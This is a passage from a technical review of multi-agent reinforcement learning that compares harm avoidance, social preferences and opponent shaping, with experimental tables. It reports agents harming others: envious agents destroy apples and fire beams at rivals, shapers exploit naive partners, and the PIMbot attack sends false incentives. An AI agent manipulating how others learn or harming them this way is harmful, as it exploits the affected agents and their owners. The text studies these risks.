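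The second test had nine batteries for a robot and a human to collect. The first battery an agent collects is worth 1, and each one after that is worth 0.1 less than the one before. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4, but if the robot and human split them five and four, they get 7.4 in total. Rewards were most equal at a selfishness of 0.5. At 0.25, the robot left itself with fewer batteries than the human, even though the human was moving at random.

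The maximum in the second part of the formula is the value the swapped position would have if the robot were playing from there, so the method doesn't have to predict what the other agent will do. A robot that has become good at dodging will therefore overestimate how safe the cat is, because the cat doesn't dodge.

The swap also requires the other agent to have similar interests. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which wouldn't benefit a cat. They suggest counting only negative rewards, such as those for physical damage, which the two agents are more likely to share. This would also bring the method closer to pure harm avoidance, since the agent would no longer try to provide the other agent with things that it likes itself. In both tests, the researchers built the swapped states by hand, using information the robot couldn't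 see, and allowed for only one other agent.

### Judging others' outcomes by one's own rewards

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) applies a similar idea to groups of learning agents. Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from an observation, an action and the next observation. It then applies this model to what it sees the others do. If eating an apple gives the agent a reward of 1, it assumes that another agent that eats an apple also receives 1. It keeps a running total of these estimated rewards for each of the others, with older rewards counting for less.

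The agent feeds these totals into a *social preference*, a term in its objective that depends on how others are doing. Benevolence, for example, adds a multiple of the others' average outcome, while inequity aversion penalises the agent for being ahead of or behind others. Mohamed and colleagues tried two ways of using the estimates. *Self-Referenced Reward* adds the social term to the agent's reward. *Self-Referenced Advantage* instead changes the policy update, so that an action becomes more likely if the others then do better than the agent's own value estimates predicted.

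A running total covers only the past, so another agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off even though apples are about to grow for it. The reward version can therefore include a *look-ahead*, which adds the value the agent would expect if it were in the other's position.

The researchers tested five agents in Escape Room, where three had to pull the lever and the best possible total was 17, five in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. The table shows average returns over eight runs, for settings chosen beforehand in separate runs:

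| Method | Escape Room, total | Cleanup, total | Cleanup, poorest agent | Harvest, total | Harvest, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no social preference | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolence, estimates in the policy update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
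| Inequity aversion, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

Agents clearly don't need to see each other's rewards to cooperate in Escape Room and Cleanup. The Harvest results are weaker. A control agent that ignored the others and only rescaled its own reward reached a total of 302, with 31 for the poorest agent. The total of 271 is therefore no evidence of concern for others, and because the runs varied so much, the total of 416 is only moderate evidence.

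The poorest agent's results matter most for harm avoidance. Benevolent agents with true rewards produced the most apples in Cleanup, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest ate nothing. An agent that adds up others' rewards can accept a large loss to one of them if the rest gain more. Agents with inequity aversion and estimated rewards each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

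Under inequity aversion, the result was 1,353 with estimated rewards and 964 with true ones, but this doesn't show that estimated rewards are better, because the agents with true rewards had no look-ahead in this comparison. They also had only a weak penalty for being ahead, since agents with true rewards and a strong penalty had collected no apples in the preliminary runs. Mohamed and colleagues think those agents stopped eating because anyone who had just eaten seemed far better off than a cleaner, but they haven't tested this explanation directly.

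The look-ahead also caused problems when agents could see only a window of 15 by 15 squares. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead collected no apples, even though the reward estimates had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. Without the look-ahead, the same agents collected 111 apples. Adding the look-ahead to agents with true rewards reduced their total from 573 to zero. The agent was estimating the value of a position from a view it had never had itself, and reacting to inequality that wasn't there. Benevolent agents that used the reward estimates in the policy update still collected about 1,280 apples.

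### What if the others value things differently?

An agent's reward model correctly estimates another agent's reward only if both agents get the same reward for the same events. Mohamed and colleagues removed this condition in Cleanup by making apples worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. Each agent then misjudged the rewards of some of the others, because it valued every apple at what it would receive itself.

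The self-referenced agents still left the poorest agent better off than agents that saw the true rewards did, with 224 against 117 under inequity aversion and 101 against 1 under benevolence. But they didn't adjust for the difference in value. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so they ended up with about twice the return. The agents that saw the true rewards didn't adjust either, so the experiment has no correct adjustment to compare against and can't settle whether projecting one's own values misleads an agent.

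A factor of two is also a mild difference. An agent that got no reward from apples would detect no harm in stripping an orchard that the others depend on. Mohamed and colleagues accept that a model of one's own reward can't handle agents whose rewards come from different events, and suggest correcting the model by observing the others' choices.

### Helping others or merely not making them worse off

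Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the agent information about what others want. In their basic setting, the agent finishes its task first and others act afterwards. The agent has a set of value functions $V$, each giving the return that somebody could expect from a given state, with a probability $P(V)$ for each. When it finishes in state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$\alpha\sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

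where $\alpha$ is a *caring coefficient* and discounting is left out. This rewards the agent for improving others' prospects as well as for not harming them. To make it care only about harm, the researchers replace $V(s')$ with $\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$, where $s_0$ is the state in which the agent started. Anyone who ends up worse off still lowers the agent's reward, but it gets no credit for making anyone better off than they were.

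Suppose two other agents can each expect a return of −5, and the agent could move a shared toy so that one expects −2 and the other −6. If both value functions are equally likely, the first rule favours moving the toy, because the average rises from −5 to −4. Under the second rule, the gain doesn't count, so the average falls to −5.5 and the agent doesn't move the toy. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found the same contrast in a grid world with a doll that several agents wanted to play with. The helpful agent left the doll close to most of the others, while the agent that only avoided harm didn't move it, because one of the others would have had further to walk.

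The minimum applies to each value function separately, so a gain for one agent can't make up for a loss to another. The agent can still harm someone in one way and compensate them in another, as long as they end up no worse off overall.

Another experiment had two agents building boxes at the same time in a workshop with a single key. The second agent followed a fixed script. Because both were acting at once, the first agent received $\alpha$ times the second's reward at every step:

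| Caring coefficient | First agent's behaviour | First agent's return | Second agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's return by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile once the coefficient exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting lowers the first agent's return by another 8 and raises the second's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if the coefficient exceeds 1. A very small amount of concern is therefore enough to prevent nearly all the harm here, and raising the coefficient above 1 only moves a loss of 8 from the second agent to the first.

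Caring about one agent can also harm another. In another example, a gardener loses 20 reward whenever somebody walks through its garden, which lies on the shortest path to an exit. An agent with a coefficient of 1 for the gardener walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, the agent gives up 50 of its own reward to build a fence, because it now counts each trespass as a loss of 200. The fence then forces a third agent to take the longer route.

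Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how an agent would obtain these value functions in practice, and they acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. If the gardener's losses were recorded as 200 instead of 20, a coefficient of 1 would be enough to get the fence built.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, assume that each agent can see the others' rewards as they come in. They adapt a model of human fairness from economics, in which agent $i$ has the utility

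$$U_i = r_i - \alpha B_i - \beta A_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward. $B_i$ is how far its reward falls below the others' on average, counting zero for anyone it isn't behind, and $A_i$ is how far its reward exceeds theirs, averaged in the same way. Hughes and colleagues compare the penalty on $B_i$ to envy and the penalty on $A_i$ to guilt. In games with many steps, agents compare running totals of recent reward, because two agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment.

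In the standard prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0 while its partner gets −3. Guilt lowers the agent's utility to $-3\beta$. If $\beta$ is above one third, the agent prefers to cooperate and get −1, which makes mutual cooperation stable. Guilt doesn't make the agent cooperate with a partner that exploits it, because cooperating with a defector gives −3, even before envy lowers it further, and defecting gives −2.

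In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents collected far more apples than groups of ordinary learners did, and two agents in each guilty group consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. An agent can learn from guilt quickly because the signal comes as soon as the agent gets ahead, long before the orchard deteriorates. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the signal, the benefit disappeared. Guilt had little effect in Harvest, and it worked in Cleanup only when most of the group was guilty. Hughes and colleagues concede that guilty agents are "quite exploitable".

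Envy was more effective in Harvest, where one envious agent among five was enough to sustain the orchard, but it did so by harming the others. Agents in this version could fire a beam that took 50 from the target and 1 from the shooter. With the envy weight of 5 that worked best, an agent in a group of five loses 12.5 in utility at each step when one other agent is 10 ahead, so it gains by giving up 1 to remove that lead. The penalties cancelled a large part of the group's gains. In a separate test, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed another agent's apples, although they got nothing from doing so. The inequity-averse agents with a total of −1,935 in Mohamed and colleagues' version of Harvest had also fired the beam at one another. Harm avoidance therefore needs the guilt term without the envy term.

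### Why it helps to treat others as fixed

All these methods leave out the same calculation. An agent with a caring coefficient $c$ that learns by policy gradient could use the update

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\big[V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + c\,V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)\big]$$

with the other agent's parameters $\theta^2$ held constant. This is the naive learner's update with a different objective, and it lacks LOLA's additional term for the other agent's learning.

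In a prisoner's dilemma without memory, the agent learns to cooperate if $c$ is above one half, which is also the threshold for a recipient to cooperate without extra reward. This is true regardless of how often its partner cooperates or how fast the partner learns, both of which a shaping agent would need to know.

If the others' policies are fixed, their behaviour is part of how the environment changes from one state to the next. The agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem with a modified reward, which standard methods such as Q-learning can solve. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues explicitly assume fixed policies for this reason. The agent may still need to know what the others will do, since the value of leaving a key somewhere depends on who will come for it, but it doesn't need to know how their policies will change. That requirement made LOLA sensitive to wrong models and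 M-FOS dependent on millions of simulated partners.

The assumption held in many of these tests because the other agents couldn't learn. The cat and the human with the batteries moved at random, and the second agent in the workshop followed a script. The assumption is false when other agents learn, because an agent's choices then also affect how the others adapt, as *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) points out. In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues and by Mohamed and colleagues, agents learned together and often cooperated anyway, but in most of these groups every agent had the same social preference.

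The workshop shows what can go wrong otherwise. With a caring coefficient above 1, the first agent lets the second go first and waits for it to return the key, which it always does because it is scripted to. If the second agent instead learned from its own reward alone, it would discover that leaving with the key saves 1, as the first agent did at a coefficient near zero, and the considerate first agent would be locked out.

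## What does shaping gain over harm avoidance, and what does it risk?

The considerate agent in the workshop is locked out because its concern for others affects only its own behaviour. The prisoner's dilemma shows what a considerate agent could gain by also shaping the other agent's behaviour. Suppose agent B is a naive learner that cares only about its own reward, and neither agent remembers earlier rounds.

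If agent A is also selfish and pays nothing, both learn to defect. If A adds more than half of B's reward to its own, A always cooperates and B learns to defect. A shaping agent could instead defect and pay B slightly more than 1 each time B cooperates, or make the same payment while also cooperating. In the last row of the table, B pays A for cooperating too:

| What A does | What B learns | A's reward | B's reward | Combined |
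|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, pays nothing | To defect | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Cooperates, pays nothing | To defect | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Defects, pays B | To cooperate | Just under −1 | Just over −2 | −3 |
| Cooperates, pays B | To cooperate | Just under −2 | Just over 0 | −2 |
| Cooperates, and each pays the other | To cooperate | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Compared with mutual defection, harm avoidance and shaping each increase the combined reward by 1. Harm avoidance raises B's reward by 2 and lowers A's by 1, while shaping gives A almost all of the gain. If A does both, the combined reward reaches its maximum, but A gets slightly less than it would under mutual defection. If B also pays A, the payments cancel and each gets a reward of −1.

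Harm avoidance restrains only the agent that practises it, whereas shaping changes the other agent's behaviour. Neither makes the outcome fair. A could split the gain equally by transferring reward to B and cooperating in a third of the rounds, which would give each agent about −1.33. But a selfish A would do better by never cooperating, and an A that gives B's reward a weight of more than one half would always cooperate.

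Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, found a similar contrast in Cleanup. When they placed an agent that maximised the group's reward among three ordinary learners, it did all the cleaning and earned nothing. They then replaced it with an agent using their own method, LASE, which gives other agents a share of its reward. The LASE agent rewarded one of the learners for cleaning and collected apples along with the other two. Both groups earned about the same in total, while four ordinary learners earned almost nothing. An agent that maximises the group's reward goes further than harm avoidance because it actively helps, but it has the same weakness when no other agent contributes.

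### What each approach requires

Shaping usually requires more information than harm avoidance, and more power over the other agent:

| Approach | Must observe | Must estimate | Must be able to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalising lost options | The environment's state | What would have happened if it had done nothing | Do its task with few side effects |
| Caring about others' returns | The state, and sometimes others' rewards | What others value | Give up some of its own reward |
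| Giving incentives, as LIO does | Others' actions, plus their policies or their observations and rewards | How incentives change the next update | Add to others' rewards |
| Reciprocating through ordinary moves | The state and everyone's actions and rewards | How each action changes another's return | Help or hurt a partner repeatedly |
| Learning to shape over whole training runs | A partner's behaviour over many episodes | Nothing explicitly | Train with a very large number of fresh partners |

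A caring agent can work with vague information. The one Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues designed doesn't need to know how many other agents there are or what actions they can take. Predicting how others learn is harder. Zhou and colleagues point out that modern learners often use a different step size for each network weight and replay old experience at random, which makes a partner's next update hard to model.

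The better choice also depends on the situation:

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Others don't learn | Harm avoidance | Incentives can't change a fixed policy |
| A single encounter | Harm avoidance, or a binding offer | Others learn only after the encounter is over |
| Unknown preferences | Penalising lost options | The agent can't tell what would reward or hurt others |
| No separate channel for rewards | Reciprocating, if the game's moves allow it | Ordinary moves can still help or hurt |
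| Persistent exploiters | Shaping if they learn, self-protection if they don't | Restraint alone gives them no reason to stop |

In a single encounter, B has no reason to believe A's promise to pay for cooperation, because A does better by keeping its reward once B has cooperated. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) cites a proof that, for this reason, letting agents give gifts doesn't change a game's equilibria. The paper's formal contracts avoid the problem by binding A before B acts.

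If an exploiter can't learn, a shaping agent can at least stop giving it reward. When Kong and colleagues paired a LASE agent with three scripted partners, the agent gave a larger share of its reward to the partner that always cleaned than to the one that always went for apples.

### When incentives leave the recipient worse off

In the example with payments, B does slightly better than under mutual defection. B can lose this advantage if A stops paying after cooperation has become a habit, as happened to the LIO recipient that kept pulling the lever in Escape Room.

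Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, proposes a measure of this harm:

$$e=\max\big(0,\;G_{\text{independent}}-G_{\text{incentivised}}\big)$$

$G_{\text{incentivised}}$ is the agent's return when agents can give each other rewards, including the rewards it receives from them. $G_{\text{independent}}$ is its return when all the agents learn without giving each other rewards. The measure captures loss but not unfairness, so it is zero for B in the third row of the first table, even though A keeps nearly the whole gain. For ShapeLLM's naive partner in the prisoner's dilemma, it would be 0.90 per round.

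Chelărescu tested LIO in a version of Escape Room where the reward for going through the open door was 1.1 instead of 10. Independent learners stayed at the start and got 0. With LIO, one agent went through the door while the other kept pulling the lever after it had stopped receiving incentives, and ended up with a reward below 0.

In the original game, independent learners both went to the closed door and got −1. An unpaid agent at the lever also gets −1, so the measure would be zero in that game. The same behaviour therefore counts as exploitation in one version but not the other, depending on how badly agents do without incentives.

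Chelărescu then gave each agent an extra action that rejected incoming rewards, though the sender still lost any reward that was rejected. This ended the exploitation but also the cooperation, and both agents went back to staying at the start, for a return of 0.

The thesis concludes that rejecting rewards usually makes cooperation fail, but this test made cooperation unusually hard. To benefit both agents, the reward one gave the other had to be more than the 1 lost at the lever and less than the 1.1 earned at the door, which left only 0.1 to share. If the door had been worth 10, any reward between 1 and 10 would have benefited both, and refusal might have been less disruptive.

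The recipient also had little reason to learn when to refuse. The rewards LIO agents give are never negative, so rejecting one can't raise the recipient's return in that episode. The benefit would come later, if the giver responded with a better offer, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't credit the refusal for that offer. Chelărescu's thesis suggests, but doesn't test, that recipients should learn when to refuse the way LIO learns what to give, by calculating how accepting a reward changes their own later behaviour.

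Agents that give rewards can lose out too. In Cleanup, two LIO agents got returns of about +100 and −60, while independent learners got about 5 each. The apple collector lost because it gave the cleaner more reward than it got from the apples, and when it tried giving less, the cleaner stopped working. A right to refuse incoming rewards wouldn't have helped the collector, because its loss came from the rewards it gave.

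### Does a right of refusal make the deal fair?

Christoffersen and colleagues let any agent veto a proposed contract before play begins. In one example, with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the contract requires a defector to pay its partner 1.5. A lone defector and its partner then get −1.5 each, so both players do better by cooperating. If both cooperate, each gets −1 and neither pays.

The proposer can also demand a fee for signing. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the agents reach the highest possible combined reward, and the proposer gets all of it except what the others would have had without a contract. Here the combined reward is −2 and B would get −2 without a contract, so A gets 0, which it can achieve by charging B a fee of 1. B gets the same reward as under mutual defection, while A does better than it did by defecting and paying for B's cooperation.

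The right to refuse therefore protects B from loss but doesn't give it a share of the gain. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who want fairness should limit the size of transfers, though this may reduce total reward. The best combined outcome is guaranteed only when there is a single proposer, so letting several agents make proposals isn't a simple remedy.

### Learners that are hard to exploit

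Another defence is to change how the recipient learns. *Swap regret* measures how much more a learner would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it played that action, if the other player's moves had stayed the same. A *no-swap-regret* learner brings its average swap regret per round towards zero. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that, over many rounds, an opponent of such a learner cannot average more than their *Stackelberg value*, which is the most a player can get by committing to a fixed strategy, possibly a randomised one, and letting the other player respond as well as it can.

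In the prisoner's dilemma without payments, B would have got 1 more in any round where it cooperated if it had defected instead. If B has no swap regret, it therefore ends up defecting almost all the time, and A can't average more than −2. This rules out extortion, but it also rules out cooperation through tit-for-tat, because the regret calculation doesn't include how A will react to B's moves.

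The defence loses less reward if A can commit to paying B to cooperate. A's Stackelberg value then rises to about −1, which A gets by defecting and paying B slightly more than 1. A no-swap-regret B would learn to accept this offer but would return to defecting if A stopped paying, a protection that the recipient in Escape Room lacked.

But the protection can take a long time to work. In an example from *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a leader can get $r/\epsilon$ from one of the follower's actions when the follower's average regret $r$ is at most $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a regret of 0.0005 per round still lets the leader get 0.5. Games with hidden information or several stages need stronger conditions than no swap regret, according to the same paper.

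Groups of learners are harder to protect from manipulation. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of sellers who use learning algorithms to set prices in a marketplace, while its owner tries to take as much profit from them as possible. Even if every seller has no swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its strategy over time. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that remove this advantage if all the sellers use them. The sellers need to know one another's payoffs, but not the owner's.

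Those algorithms compute an equilibrium among the sellers in every round, which can take too long in large games. Collina and colleagues prove that, if a widely held assumption in computer science is true, no efficient method can give the same protection in all games.

Making a learner impossible to manipulate isn't always desirable. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) cites contract settings in which both sides do better when the learner can be manipulated.

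### Is shaping bargaining or manipulation?

People routinely pay others to do things they wouldn't otherwise do, and Yang and colleagues present LIO as a version of this. Christoffersen and colleagues give an example in a simulated traffic merge, where an ambulance is stuck behind a line of cars. The ambulance loses 100 reward for every step it is delayed, while each car loses only 1. The cars have no reason to let it through unless it gives them some of its reward, and a contract to do so can leave both sides better off.

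*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) likewise uses agreements that transfer rewards without dictating actions, partly because required actions are harder to specify and enforce. A recipient can still decide that the transferred reward isn't worth the work.

The argument against shaping is that it gives one agent access to how another learns. The review *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) raises the concern that a recipient may adopt a policy against its own interests without realising it. For example, an agent in Harvest with unlimited rewards to give could reward the others for not exploring, then keep most of the apples. Chelărescu also sees an ethical problem with a central planner whose reasoning is hidden and whose rewards and punishments nobody can refuse.

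*PIMbot* (2023) shows how a robot could abuse the reward channel. Recipients don't check incoming incentives, so an attacker can send false ones much larger than any reward from the environment and discourage other robots from acting at all.

Shaping through ordinary moves can be just as harmful. The shaper in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* couldn't alter its partner's rewards directly, yet it left the partner far worse off than mutual defection would have. The paper warns that opponents could exploit models that keep learning from their interactions, even without knowing anything about those models or controlling them. Zhou and colleagues worry that agents with more computing power will exploit simpler ones and widen existing gaps in resources. Khan and colleagues, who built Shaper, accept that shaping "can be used for good and bad", but argue that it has often led to more cooperation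 than naive learning.

The bargaining argument is convincing when the recipient knows the terms, can refuse them and can stop cooperating when payment stops, but LIO guarantees none of these conditions. The payment must also have value outside the learning process. If A pays in money, B's owner can spend it. If the payment is only a number added to B's training signal, B still learns to cooperate, but its owner gets only the environment reward of −3 while A defects, so for that owner the payment is closer to tampering than to trade.

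### Could a shaper also count harm to the recipient?

A shaping agent could include the recipient's losses in its own objective. For A and B, this might be

$$V^A-\lambda\,\max(0,\;b-V^B)$$

where $V^A$ and $V^B$ are their returns, $b$ is the least that B should get, and $\lambda$ is the weight on any shortfall. A would still model how B learns, but it would lose by pushing B below $b$.

This matters most when A can impose penalties. If A can take slightly more than 1 from B whenever B defects, B learns to cooperate whether A cooperates or defects. A would then defect if it were selfish, getting 0 and leaving B with −3. But if $b$ is −1 and $\lambda$ is above one half, A does better by cooperating too. Each then gets −1, and A rarely has to impose the penalty once B has learned to cooperate.

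The choice of $b$ determines what counts as harm. If A sets $b$ at −2, B's return under mutual defection, A can defect and give B just enough reward to make it cooperate, keeping almost the whole gain. If A sets $b$ at 0, the return B would get by exploiting an unconditional cooperator, even mutual cooperation counts as harming B. A strict rule against harm would then stop A from discouraging exploitation.

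No published study appears to have tested a shaper with this kind of protection for the recipient. Rewarding ShapeLLM's shaper for both players' combined payoff would at least make its partner's losses lower its own reward. Although only the shaper cooperates in that game's equilibrium, a trained shaper could get a higher combined payoff by teaching its partner to cooperate. Central designers that give agents incentives to raise the group's total reward include recipients' returns in their objective, but that total can rise while one recipient loses.

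LASE is probably the closest to a combined approach among agents that make their own payments. A LASE agent gives another agent a larger share of its reward when the other agent's action helped it more than usual. In one Cleanup run with four LASE agents, a single agent did all the cleaning and got no environment reward, but received the most gifts. On a scale where 1 is perfect equality, the group scored 0.80 after gifts, while four agents that maximised the group's reward scored 0.50.

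But LASE measures only how other agents affect it, not the reverse. It also compares each of the other agent's actions with what that agent usually does. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, if the partner cooperates with probability $q$, the share of reward that LASE gives it for cooperating is $1-q$, so a partner that always cooperates would receive nothing. This may be why two LASE agents settled at cooperating about 93% of the time. Kong and colleagues leave open what would happen if recipients could refuse gifts.

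A test of the combined objective would also need a way to choose $b$ in larger games. In the prisoner's dilemma, −1 is an obvious choice because each player gets that reward when both cooperate. The choice is less clear in Cleanup, where some agents have to clean while others eat, and equal treatment could mean taking turns at the river or fully compensating the cleaner.
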